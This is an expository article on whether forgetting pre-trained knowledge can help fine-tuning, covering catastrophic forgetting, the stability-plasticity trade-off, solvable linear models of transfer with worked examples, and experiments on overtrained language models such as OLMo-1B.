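# Can Forgetting Pre-trained Knowledge Help Fine-tuning? Evidence on Stability and Plasticity

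## Fine-tuning, forgetting, and the trade-off between stability and plasticity

Developers usually train a neural network in two stages. Pre-training, the first and longer stage, uses broad data, such as a large sample of text from the web. Fine-tuning then continues training the same network on a narrower task, such as answering dental exam questions or writing code in an unusual programming language. This is the target task, which many papers call the downstream task. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights, the adjustable numbers that determine the network's output, and changes them, so a fine-tuned model often does worse at things it could do before.

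Most research treats this forgetting as damage and looks for ways to prevent it. A smaller line of work holds that some of what a network learns in pre-training hurts its performance on the target task. Three questions are easy to confuse in this debate: whether performance on the target task improves, whether the older abilities survive, and whether the improvement depends on losing them. Fine-tuning usually improves performance on the target task and often damages older abilities, but the fact that both happen is not, on its own, evidence that the damage helped.

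### What an update does to an old ability

Pre-training and fine-tuning use the same procedure. The network makes a prediction for a training example, and a loss function scores how wrong it is. The training algorithm then computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This repeats thousands or millions of times. The learning rate sets the size of each step. Weight decay, a common addition, also pulls every weight a little toward zero at each step, so weights slowly shrink unless the data keep pushing them away from zero.

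During ordinary fine-tuning the loss covers examples of the target task and nothing else. The same weights also carry everything the network learned earlier, so each step changes old predictions as a side effect. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, give a formula for the size of this side effect in a language model, which predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Write g_old for the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to some correct old prediction, and g_new for the same gradient on the new token. One update on the new token then has roughly this effect:

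change in log-probability of the old prediction ≈ learning rate × (g_old · g_new)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. For example, if a network has only two weights, with g_old = (1, 2) and g_new = (3, −2), the products are 3 and −4, which add up to −1. At a learning rate of 0.01, the update lowers the log-probability of the old prediction by 0.01, so its probability falls by about one per cent. If g_new were (3, −1) instead, the sum would be +1 and the update would improve the old prediction. Nothing in the procedure favours one sign over the other. The formula is an approximation that holds for a single small step.

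Ren and colleagues describe two ways that negative terms can cause damage, which they call collision and erosion. In collision, one or a few updates conflict strongly with an existing prediction, typically because the new data contain a token to which the model assigned a very low probability while it was confident in another. In erosion, many updates each conflict slightly with the old behaviour, and the small losses add up over a long run.

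The learning rate used in fine-tuning affects how much a model forgets, as well as how fast it learns. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small models of 6 million weights on English text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until each reached the same loss. Models fine-tuned at lower rates retained more of their English. At very low rates, halving the rate doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting.

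### Catastrophic forgetting and the stability-plasticity dilemma

The problem came to light in 1989, when the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 through 9+1, and 1+2 through 1+9) until it got all of them right, then trained it on the 17 facts that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones facts fell from 100% to 20% within the first five trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in networks that studied items one after another, as people do in memory experiments.

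People gradually forget old material when they learn something similar. In a 1959 experiment that McCloskey and Cohen used as their comparison, Barnes and Underwood had subjects learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The subjects forgot the first list slowly. Researchers use the term catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, for a large, abrupt loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. McCloskey and Cohen, like Ratcliff, attributed it to the single set of shared weights in neural networks, which also lets the networks generalise from examples.

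How complete forgetting appears depends on how it is measured. The first studies counted an item as forgotten once the network's output was too far from the correct answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long the network took to relearn the old items, and often found that it recovered very quickly after apparently total forgetting. French adds that later work found forgetting that was less easily reversed.

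Modern networks still forget earlier tasks when trained on new ones. Marek and colleagues trained a 2-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on addition, then reversing digits, then sorting them, then addition modulo 1000. Accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. When they mixed in examples of the earlier tasks that the model itself had generated, a technique called replay, the forgetting disappeared.

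The stability-plasticity dilemma is the problem of how a brain, or any learning system, can learn new things quickly without losing what it has already learned. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces the name to his own 1980 work. Stability is how well a model keeps its earlier abilities during further training. Plasticity, in its simplest sense, is how well the model performs on a new task after training on it.

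A network can be too plastic or too stable. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, place catastrophic forgetting at one end of a continuum and entrenchment, where early learning leaves later learning with little effect, at the other. They explain entrenchment by the way older networks update their weights. Each unit squashes its input to a value between 0 and 1, and the training rule multiplies the error by the slope of the squashing curve before changing any weights. That slope is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 and about 0.01 at an output of 0.99. If early training has pushed a unit's output to 0.99, that output can be completely wrong for a new item and the unit's weights will still barely change. In their simulations, adding a constant of 0.1 to the slope removed the advantage of items learned early, although a study from 2000 had found that the advantage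 survived a similar change.

### Measuring forgetting and intransigence

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, quantified both stability and plasticity. Their two measures track a model's accuracy on held-out tests as it trains on one task after another. *Normative Loss Landscape Navigation* (Aguilar, Herbozo Contreras and colleagues, 2026) still uses them as its scores for stability and plasticity.

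- Forgetting on an old task = the best accuracy at any earlier stage − the accuracy now.
- Intransigence on a new task = the accuracy of a reference model after joint training on all the tasks so far − the accuracy of the sequential model just after it trains on the new task.

Lower is better for both. The table uses made-up figures for a model that trains on arithmetic, then spelling, then chemistry. The spelling reference comes from joint training on arithmetic and spelling, and the chemistry reference comes from joint training on all three.

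| Accuracy (%) | Arithmetic | Spelling | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| After arithmetic | 80 | – | – |
| After spelling | 84 | 75 | – |
| After chemistry | 60 | 70 | 66 |
| Joint-training reference | – | 73 | 72 |

At the end, forgetting is 84 − 60 = 24 points on arithmetic and 75 − 70 = 5 points on spelling, an average of 14.5. Forgetting is measured from the best past score, which for arithmetic is 84 because spelling practice happened to raise it from the original 80. Measuring from 80 would give a loss of only 20 points and leave out that gain. Intransigence is 72 − 66 = 6 points on chemistry. On spelling it is 73 − 75 = −2, which means that sequential training beat joint training.

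Six points of intransigence do not show that the earlier tasks harmed chemistry. Testing for harm requires a comparison with a model trained on chemistry alone from random weights. If that model reached only 50%, the arithmetic and spelling stages would have improved chemistry by 16 points despite the intransigence. Negative transfer occurs when earlier training leaves the target task worse than a stated baseline without that training, so a claim of negative transfer means little unless the baseline is known. Joint training is also often impossible with large pre-trained models because outsiders cannot get the pre-training data. Studies of fine-tuning can use simpler measures instead. For example, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses the loss on the fine-tuning task to measure plasticity and the preservation of the pre-training loss to measure stability.

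Forgetting and intransigence tend to trade off. A penalty that holds the weights near their old values reduces forgetting but increases intransigence. Chaudhry and colleagues nonetheless interpret a strong trade-off as a sign that the network has no capacity left or that the method uses its capacity badly. Marek and colleagues take a similar view. They think the trade-off depends on whether the training objective includes anything that preserves old behaviour and whether the network has spare capacity.

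### Two meanings of plasticity

Many papers use "plasticity" to mean readiness to change rather than final performance. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) defines it as a network's ability to adapt its weights when it trains on unfamiliar data. Ren and colleagues likewise measure how strongly a learning signal at the output reaches the layers below. Other papers combine performance with speed. *Comparison of Input-Data Matrix Representations Used for Continual Learning* divides a model's score on the new task by the number of epochs, or passes through the data, that it needs to converge.

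Different meanings of plasticity can rank the same models differently. Suppose one model reaches 90% after ten epochs and another reaches 60% after three. Dividing score by epochs gives 0.09 and 0.20, so the model with the lower score counts as more than twice as plastic. Measuring plasticity by weight change can also favour the worse model. A pre-trained model that already solves most of the target task barely changes its weights in fine-tuning, while a randomly initialised network changes its weights a great deal and may still perform worse. Whether forgetting helps the target task is a question about final performance. "Loss of plasticity" usually means a decline in a network's ability to learn new things as a result of earlier training, which matters for the target task only when it lowers the final score or increases the training needed to reach it.

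### Why losing knowledge might help

*A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides the literature into harmful and beneficial forgetting. Forgetting is harmful when the user wants the model to keep its abilities while it adapts. The survey counts forgetting as beneficial when it reduces overfitting (memorising training examples instead of the pattern behind them), removes private data on request, or removes old knowledge to make room for new learning. Only this last use, which papers call selective, active or graceful forgetting, bears directly on fine-tuning for a target task.

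The idea that forgetting can help learning comes partly from research on human memory. Anderson and Hulbert (2021), in *Active Forgetting*, review evidence that the prefrontal cortex actively suppresses memories, which may, among other things, make learning easier. Grossberg argues that the motor settings that controlled an infant's body are no use to the adult, so the brain does well to overwrite them. Neither shows that a pre-trained network benefits from forgetting. The argument for networks consists of three claims that need different evidence.

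Some pre-trained knowledge may mislead a model on the target task. For example, a word may have an everyday sense in most web text but a technical one in contracts. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025) start from this claim in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* and object that ordinary fine-tuning treats all pre-trained knowledge alike. An experiment would support the claim if removing the suspect knowledge raised the target score above that of ordinary fine-tuning, while removing a similar amount of unrelated knowledge did not. Without that control, the gain could come from disturbing the weights rather than from removing that particular knowledge.

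Even correct pre-trained knowledge may hinder fine-tuning by taking up a model's limited capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores 2 to 4 bits per weight. Reaching a given quality with the least compute in pre-training takes some 7 to 20 tokens of text per weight, but developers who want small models that need little compute to run may use up to 60,000. To test whether such models run out of capacity, Marek and colleagues varied the length of pre-training for a 6-million-weight model, and separately pre-trained models of different sizes to the same loss. They then fine-tuned the models from English to Spanish, penalizing any change in the old predictions with varying strength. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot severely. With a strong penalty, the small or long-trained models failed to reach that target. Larger models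 forgot less.

This is good evidence that a nearly full network has to overwrite something, but much weaker evidence that deliberate forgetting helps, since ordinary fine-tuning did the overwriting on its own. An advocate would have to show that deliberately clearing space gives a better final score than ordinary fine-tuning, and that the advantage shrinks as networks grow.

Long training may leave weights hard to train further, whatever knowledge they hold. Entrenchment in the older networks was a version of this. This explanation would gain support if resetting some weights to near-random values, regardless of their content, improved later learning, or if two networks with equal abilities but different training histories differed in how well they learned the next task. Ren and colleagues report something close to the first result. After long training, restoring a model's final layer recovered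 part of its lost ability to learn.

One finding can fit all three claims. If a model with longer pre-training performs worse after fine-tuning, the extra training may have added misleading knowledge, used up the model's capacity, or made the weights harder to change.

### The case against

People fine-tune because pre-trained knowledge makes the target task easier to learn and because training from scratch has become too expensive. Jiang and colleagues favour selective forgetting, but they agree that pre-training generally improves results and efficiency. Pre-training can also protect against interference. French describes a study in which McRae and Hetherington pre-trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain and found that later learning no longer caused catastrophic interference. The usual explanation is that the network had already learned the domain's regularities,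 so new items resembled old ones and did not conflict with them.

On this view, losing pre-trained knowledge is wasteful, and a test on the target task can miss much of the loss. Marek and colleagues list robustness, reasoning and safety behaviour among the things fine-tuning can degrade. Their replay experiments show that a network with spare capacity can learn a new task and keep the old ones, which makes it hard to argue that learning requires forgetting.

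How much forgetting matters depends on what the model is for. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* takes the position that transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network for another task, does not need stability at all. That is reasonable for a model that will only ever classify X-rays. But showing that forgetting helps takes more than showing that it does no harm, because the model must score higher on the target task without its old abilities than with them.

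## Theory: solvable models of when a pre-trained start helps or hurts

In linear regression, we can calculate how much of the error on a target task comes from leftover pre-training, which is hard to do in a large network. Several groups have derived exact formulas for the error of a model that learns one linear task and then another, so a pre-trained start can be compared directly with a fresh one. These models are far simpler than any network in use, but they show how old knowledge can do harm and how much of it is worth forgetting.

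### A network that reduces to one vector

In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025) analyse a deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but none of the nonlinear steps that ordinary networks have between layers. The layers multiply out to a single vector of d numbers, one per input feature. The output is the sum of the inputs weighted by those numbers, so learning a task means finding the right vector.

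The source task, used for pre-training, and the target task each have a true vector of length 1. The angle θ between these vectors measures how different the tasks are. At 0° they are identical, and at 90° the source vector gives no information about the target. Both tasks use the same kind of random input and differ only in their correct answers. Source data are unlimited, so pre-training recovers the source vector exactly. The network then trains on n target examples, whose answers contain random noise of variance σ². The results depend heavily on γ = n/d, the number of target examples per dimension.

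The error is the expected squared distance between the learned vector and the true one. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 1. Tahir and colleagues define transferability as a difference between two errors on the target task:

transferability = error after training from scratch − error after transfer

Both networks train on the same target examples. A negative value is negative transfer, with training from scratch as the baseline.

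In the limit of many dimensions, the error from scratch is:

- for γ below 1: (1 − γ) + γσ²/(1 − γ)
- for γ above 1: σ²/(γ − 1)

With 100 dimensions and 20 examples, γ is 0.2. The training inputs span only 20 of the 100 directions, and gradient descent changes the vector only along those 20. A network that starts from tiny weights therefore ends up with roughly zero in the other 80, which produces the 1 − γ term. The other term comes from fitting the noise and grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

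### Retraining the last layer or the whole network

The cheapest way to reuse a pre-trained network is to freeze everything except the last layer. In this model that is very restrictive. Tahir and colleagues start pre-training from tiny weights, and they prove that the hidden layers then keep only one direction, that of the source vector. Retraining the last layer can stretch, shrink or flip that vector but cannot turn it. The error is

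sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2)

and the first term remains however many target examples there are. Without noise, and with many examples, this beats training from scratch only while γ is below cos²θ. At 45° that means up to 50 examples per 100 dimensions. At 70° it means fewer than 12.

Fine-tuning the whole network gives a different result:

- for γ below 1: error after fine-tuning = error from scratch + (1 − γ)(1 − 2cos θ)
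- for γ above 1: error after fine-tuning = error from scratch

So transfer is positive when cos θ is above 1/2 (an angle below 60°) and negative when it is below 1/2. The number of target examples changes the size of the effect but not its sign.

The cause is the same gap in coverage. Fine-tuning replaces the source values with ones that fit the new data in the directions that the target examples cover. In the remaining directions the gradient is zero, so the source values stay, whereas training from scratch leaves zeros there. Pre-training therefore helps when the source vector is closer to the target than zero is. The squared distance to the target is 2 − 2cos θ from the source and 1 from zero, and the two are equal at 60°. Beyond that angle, pre-training hurts because fine-tuning fails to overwrite the source values in the uncovered directions. Once there are more examples than dimensions,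 the data determine every direction, so fine-tuning erases the source vector and pre-training does not affect the final error.

Which old knowledge is misleading also depends on the fine-tuning method. Suppose the target vector is the exact opposite of the source vector. Retraining the last layer solves the task almost perfectly, because it only has to flip a sign. For full fine-tuning without noise, the formula gives an error of 4(1 − γ), four times the error of training from scratch.

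With noisy source data, the source and target must be even more closely aligned for fine-tuning to help, because the pre-trained vector then contains errors that also remain in the uncovered directions. Tahir and colleagues extend the formula to a limited source dataset. With twice as many source examples as dimensions and a source noise variance of 0.5, cos θ must exceed 0.75 (an angle below about 41°) for fine-tuning to beat a fresh start.

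### Partial forgetting: a worked example

The example below multiplies the pre-trained vector by a factor c before fine-tuning. Setting c = 1 gives ordinary fine-tuning, c = 0 gives a fresh start, and values in between keep part of the vector. The calculation uses published formulas from Tahir and colleagues and one other paper, but neither paper works through this example.

That other paper, Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, gives the solution for a one-layer network that fine-tunes until its training error is zero. The final vector matches the target in the covered directions and the starting vector in all the others. Without label noise, and averaging over random inputs, the errors on the two tasks are then:

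target error = (1 − γ)(1 − 2c·cos θ + c²)

source error = γ(2 − 2cos θ) + (1 − γ)(1 − c)²

At c = 1 the target error is (1 − γ)(2 − 2cos θ), which matches the fine-tuning formula of Tahir and colleagues at zero noise. The table uses γ = 0.2. The last row for each angle sets c = cos θ, which minimizes the target error.

| Angle θ | Factor c | Target error | Source error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70° | 1 (keep everything) | 1.05 | 0.26 |
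| 70° | 0 (fresh start) | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 70° | 0.34 (cos θ) | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 45° | 1 (keep everything) | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 45° | 0 (fresh start) | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 45° | 0.71 (cos θ) | 0.40 | 0.19 |

At 70°, a fresh start does better than ordinary fine-tuning, and keeping about a third of the source vector does better still. At 45°, pre-training helps a great deal, and shrinking the vector by 29% helps a little more. Partial forgetting beats both ordinary fine-tuning and a fresh start at every angle between 0° and 90°.

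Lowering c from 1 to cos θ reduces the target error by 0.35 at 70° and by 0.07 at 45°, and it raises the source error by the same amounts. The gain and the loss both equal (1 − γ)(1 − cos θ)² at every angle. In this model, improvement on the new task depends on losing part of the old one, because both tasks use the same weights in the uncovered directions.

We can choose c without knowing θ in advance. Retraining the last layer amounts to fitting a single multiplier for the source vector, and Tahir and colleagues prove that this multiplier equals cos θ on average. For a one-layer network, fitting the multiplier first and then fine-tuning everything would therefore come close to matching the best row of the table.

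A given amount of shrinking removes less of the source vector as layers are added. Shachaf and colleagues prove that fine-tuning a network with several layers also rescales the surviving part of the source vector, by a factor that depends on how much the whole vector has grown. With vectors of length 1 and no noise, that factor is exactly 1, so the 60° boundary holds at any depth. After shrinking, however, the vector grows back during fine-tuning, and the surviving part grows with it. In a two-layer network at 70°, if both layers shrink equally, a start at c = 0.34 ends with about 0.45 of the source vector in the uncovered directions, and the target error is 0.72 instead of 0.71. Starting at about c = 0.22 would reach the best value. In the limit of infinitely many layers, fine-tuning undoes the shrinkage entirely and the error returns to 1.05. The weaker effect in deeper networks matters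 for shrink-and-perturb, which applies the same idea to real networks.

### Changing the baseline

Tahir and colleagues compare transfer with an unregularized network trained from scratch. Near γ = 1, this network fits the noise so badly that almost any alternative has lower error. Retraining the last layer therefore shows positive transfer there even at 90°, where the source vector is useless. This advantage disappeared when they simulated a 500-dimensional network and tuned the weight decay of the from-scratch baseline. The table above avoids this problem because the best penalty without label noise is zero, so 0.80 is already the error of a well-tuned network trained from scratch.

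With noisy labels a fairer opponent is ridge regression, which fits the target examples while penalising large weights. Boharon and Dar (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models*, use it as the baseline, with the penalty tuned to its best value. Under their assumptions no method that ignores the pre-trained models can do better. Their transfer method also uses a penalty, but one that pulls the weights toward the pre-trained vectors instead of toward zero. With a single pre-trained model, transfer wins when

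D + d·s/(|d − N| − 1) < B

where D is the expected squared distance between the source and target vectors, s is the variance of the noise in the source labels, N is the number of source examples and B is the expected squared length of the target vector.

Without source noise, the condition is D < B, which again means that the source vector must lie closer to the target than zero does. But the angle at the boundary is about 45° instead of 60°, because Boharon and Dar take the source vector to be the target plus a random offset, which makes it longer than the target. An angle threshold from one model therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another.

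The noise term depends on how the source model was trained. It becomes very large when N is close to d, because a model with about as many examples as weights overfits the noise most. Of two models trained on the same source task, one can therefore help while the other hurts. Using several pre-trained models makes the condition for positive transfer easier to meet, since their separate errors partly cancel, and in the simulations adding models turned negative transfer into positive.

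When a source model is trained on fewer examples than it has weights, its weight vector comes out too short, by a factor of N/d on average. Boharon and Dar also prove that scaling the vector back up can help only with more than 1 + d/N such models, so a single short, noisy source vector is better left short. In experiments with correlated inputs, they tuned the scale on held-out data, and with few pre-trained models the best scale sometimes shrank the source vector. That agrees with the worked example, although the data were again synthetic.

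### Where the linear picture may fail

Tahir and colleagues tested part of their theory on two-layer ReLU networks. The target task was to imitate a fixed network of 100 units, and the source task was to imitate the same network with a fraction of those units removed. A simple version of the theory predicts that transfer turns negative where the part of the target that the pre-trained features cannot express equals the measured error of training from scratch. This prediction was roughly right, and it became more accurate with more target data.

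This test retrained only the last layer, so it does not check the 60° result for full fine-tuning. The source network was the target network with parts missing, so pre-training could leave something out but could not teach a unit that the target did not need. The ReLU results therefore support the claim that missing features cause negative transfer, while the claim that misleading features also cause it rests on the linear calculation.

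When 90% of the units were missing from the source, a pre-training penalty that kept the weights near their random starting values prevented negative transfer. The penalty's strength was chosen by the target error. Without it, the pre-trained model did worse than a fresh start at nearly every size of target dataset. Less specialised features carried over better. A separate linear model, which aims to explain why very long pre-training can hurt, belongs with the experiments on pre-training length.

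Real data also vary more in some directions than in others, which a single angle ignores. Shachaf and colleagues show that the effect of a mismatch between source and target depends on the directions in which they differ. They simulated 1,000 dimensions, of which 50 varied strongly. When the source and target vectors differed only in the strong directions, the error was higher at first but fell to zero well before the examples outnumbered the dimensions, because the data soon corrected the mistakes. Differences confined to the weak directions caused less error with very few examples but lasted much longer. Fine-tuning therefore removes wrong knowledge about common patterns without help, and any case for deliberate forgetting is stronger for mistakes about patterns that are rare in the target data.

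The most serious limit is that the two tasks contradict each other. The same input has different correct answers in the source and target tasks, and a single vector cannot give both. A language model usually receives a signal of which task it faces, such as an instruction or a change of language, and a large enough network can learn to respond differently to each. The small transformer that Marek and colleagues trained with replay learned to do this. The exact trade-off between old and new accuracy in the table arises because the tasks conflict and share every weight.

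### Similar tasks lower error but not always forgetting

*Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (Lin, Ju and colleagues, 2023) extends the linear model to a sequence of tasks. Each task has n examples, and the model has p > n weights. Training on each task starts from the previous task's final weights and continues until the training error is zero. Forgetting is measured as the rise in a task's error since the model finished training on it, rather than since its best past score, so it is negative if training on later tasks reduced that error.

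For two tasks with vectors of length 1 and no noise, their formula simplifies to

forgetting = (n/p) × (squared distance between the tasks − (1 − n/p))

With n/p = 0.2, training on a second, identical task lowers the error on the first task by 0.16, since the model learns more about the first task from the second batch of examples. If the two tasks are at 90°, the error rises by 0.24. In the formula for the error on the newest task, the boundary between help and harm is again 60°, even though the first task now has only n examples instead of unlimited data.

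The average error over all tasks always falls as the tasks become more similar, but forgetting can rise. Lin and colleagues give an example with four tasks, where tasks 1 and 2 use the same features and tasks 3 and 4 use entirely different ones. By their formula, making tasks 1 and 2 less alike reduces forgetting when n is more than about 38% of p, and increases it in larger models.

This result comes from how forgetting is scored. If task 2 resembles task 1, the model does very well on task 2 right after training on it, so training on tasks 3 and 4 can undo more. If the two differ, the model does worse on task 2 at that point, and there is less to undo. A low forgetting score can therefore mean that the model never learned much. Likewise, when p grows and n stays fixed, forgetting goes to zero, but the error approaches that of a model that always outputs zero.

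The pattern also appeared in a small convolutional network that Lin and colleagues trained on a sequence of tasks using handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In each task, the network had to decide whether the digit in an image belonged to a certain set. With two tasks, forgetting fell as the sets overlapped more, but with four, it rose as the first two sets overlapped more. Each result is an average over only three runs.

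### How strongly to hold on to old weights

Shrinking changes the starting point. Another way to set the balance between stability and plasticity is a penalty that pulls the weights toward their previous values throughout training. Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, worked out how strong that pull should be. Their model learns T tasks in a row. For each one it minimises

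squared error on the current task + λ·d·(squared distance from the previous weights)

The model fits each task fully, including its noise, when λ is near zero, and barely changes when λ is very large. Each task's true vector varies randomly around a shared average, and the score is the mean error over all tasks seen so far.

They prove that the best fixed λ grows nearly in proportion to the number of tasks, as T/ln T. For inputs of variance 1 and large T it is approximately

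λ = 2αT / ln(4αT·S/V)

where α is n/d, S is the squared length of the shared average vector, and V combines the label noise with the variation between tasks. The formula balances two errors. One is the influence of the starting weights, which fades roughly as exp(−2αT/λ), so a strong pull makes it last. The other is noise picked up from recent tasks, which is roughly V/(2λ), so a strong pull reduces it. The logarithm is there because the starting weights in this model are all zero and contain nothing worth keeping. Without it, the pull would be too strong to move the model away from them in time.

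In simulations, models with a weak pull toward their old weights improved quickly and then plateaued at an error level set by the noise, while models with too strong a pull hardly learned. If there is no noise and all tasks share one vector, the best pull strength goes to zero and stability has no value. In this theory, stability helps because each task is a noisy sample of something all tasks share, and holding on to old weights averages the samples.

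Karpel and colleagues checked the rule on MNIST with a linear model and a two-layer ReLU network. Each task was to classify whether a digit was below 5, using the same 500 training images with a fresh 20% of the labels flipped at random, and in some runs also a slightly different labelling rule. The best pull grew with T about as predicted, although its value in the linear model matched the formula only after they removed correlations between the pixels. Because the tasks are nearly identical, the result does not show how strong the pull should be when the next task is really new.

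Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, obtained the same balance without a penalty, by stopping after a fixed number of gradient steps on each task. The best step size shrinks as ln T/T, where T is the number of tasks, so the best step for 1,000 tasks is about 3% of the best step for 10. The final error is nearly the same as with the best pull. Small steps act like a pull toward the old weights, which gives a reason for the finding by Marek and colleagues that low learning rates reduce forgetting. The best step size is also smaller when the starting weights are closer to the shared vector, so a good pre-trained model calls for smaller steps in fine-tuning.

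A developer who cares about one target task needs a different calculation, since the score above averages over old and new tasks alike. For a single pre-trained model, the best pull in the analysis by Boharon and Dar is

label noise variance / (n × expected squared error of the pre-trained vector per dimension)

Few or noisy target examples favour stability. Many clean examples favour plasticity, and so does a poor pre-trained model.

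Both kinds of result assume that future tasks will resemble past ones. Karpel and Soudry also studied tasks whose true vectors oscillate in a regular cycle, and scored the model only on tasks at the same point in the cycle as the latest one. The best step size, found by numerical search, stayed well above zero even as the number of tasks went to infinity, so a model that has to keep up with change should keep forgetting at a steady rate.

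A uniform pull can also hold back the wrong weights. Karpel and Soudry prove that, for a single task without noise and with fewer examples than weights, if the target differs from the starting weights in only a few places, a penalty that leaves those weights free can beat the best uniform pull by an arbitrarily large factor. The uniform pull is best only when every weight has to move equally far. On MNIST inputs, the weight-by-weight penalty did substantially better when an artificial target depended on 100 randomly chosen pixels, while the uniform pull did best when the target depended equally on all the pixels. However, they computed the weight-by-weight penalty from the true target vector, which developers don't have, so a method that must guess which weights to free could gain at most this much.

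## Experiments that change pre-training: its length, settings and data

Researchers can write down the leftover part of pre-training for linear models but not for real networks. They have instead varied the length of pre-training, the settings of the training algorithm and the data, then fine-tuned every version in the same way and compared the results.

### Longer pre-training and worse fine-tuned models

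Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested developers' usual assumption that a better pre-trained model makes a better fine-tuned one. They used OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. Its developers published checkpoints, or copies of the weights saved at intervals during pre-training, so outsiders can fine-tune the model as it stood after 2.3 trillion tokens and after 3 trillion. For each checkpoint, Springer and colleagues tried several learning rates and kept the one with the best score on the fine-tuning task. They averaged three fine-tuning runs.

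Before fine-tuning, the model improved on every test as pre-training went on. This changed after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example conversations so that it follows requests. When tuned on the Anthropic-HH dataset, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion one on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions, and lower on PIQA and HellaSwag, two tests of common sense. It did about as well as a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pre-training gave no benefit after this tuning.

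Beyond some length, more pre-training makes a model worse after later changes to its weights. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, and they call the length at which the decline begins the inflection point. For OLMo-1B, it was about 2.5 trillion tokens.

Fine-tuning the model to answer questions about images, using a method called LLaVA, gave different results. The score on the image task kept rising with longer pre-training, and only the model's old abilities suffered. On PIQA, the loss was large enough that the model with longer pre-training ended up worse than the one with shorter pre-training. On other text benchmarks, the gap between the original and the fine-tuned model widened with longer pre-training.

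The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger one may not have trained long enough to reach its inflection point. Some widely used models have trained on many more tokens per weight, such as Llama-3-8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

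### Controlled runs with small models

The OLMo checkpoints all come from one training run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pre-trained their own models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. In each run, the learning rate followed a complete cosine schedule down to zero. The main results are for a model of 30 million weights, whose longest run had more than 4,000 tokens per weight.

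They first added random noise to the weights of each finished model. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training, a pattern they call progressive sensitivity. They measured the damage in perplexity, a score based on the average loss per token, where lower is better. Early in pre-training, the model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, so the noisy version improved too. Later, sensitivity grew faster and the noisy version got worse. With more noise, this turning point came earlier.

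The same pattern appeared when models were fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate on mathematics, code, question answering and three kinds of text classification. Forgetting of web text increased steadily with the length of pre-training, and higher learning rates made it worse. At high enough rates, models with very long pre-training also did worse on some of the fine-tuning tasks.

In practice, developers choose the learning rate that gives the best score on the target task. When Springer and colleagues did this, long pre-training still worsened perplexity on web text for four of the six tasks, but it worsened target-task performance for only two, both classification. The outcome depends on how the best learning rate changes with longer pre-training. If it falls sharply, the smaller steps make up for the longer-trained model's greater sensitivity, and both old and new abilities improve. If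 it falls slowly, only the old abilities suffer, and if it stays the same, both do.

### A linear model of overtraining

Springer and colleagues also give a solvable model in which long pre-training does damage. The model is a two-layer linear network with d inputs and d outputs. Its pre-training task consists of d features, each of which links one input direction to one output direction with a strength σ. Earlier theory had shown that such a network, starting from tiny weights, learns its features one at a time, strongest first. The network therefore learns more features the longer it is pre-trained, and learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ².

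Now add random noise of variance γ² to every weight. (Here γ is the scale of the noise, not the ratio of examples to dimensions.) To produce a feature of strength σ, each layer has to contribute √σ. Noise in one layer then passes through the √σ in the other, which adds dγ²σ to the expected loss. The same happens with the layers swapped, so the total is 2dγ²σ. Learning the nth feature changes the loss after noise by

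2dγ²σ − σ² = (2dγ² − σ)σ

This is exact when the layers share each feature equally and a lower bound otherwise. The loss after noise rises once the next feature's strength falls below 2dγ². The table uses made-up values: d = 4, γ² = 0.125 (so 2dγ² = 1), and feature strengths of 3, 2, 0.8 and 0.4.

| Features learned | Loss without noise | Change in loss after noise | Loss after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
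| None | 13.80 | – | 14.80 |
| 3 | 4.80 | −6.00 | 8.80 |
| 3, 2 | 0.80 | −2.00 | 6.80 |
| 3, 2, 0.8 | 0.16 | +0.16 | 6.96 |
| 3, 2, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.00 | +0.24 | 7.20 |

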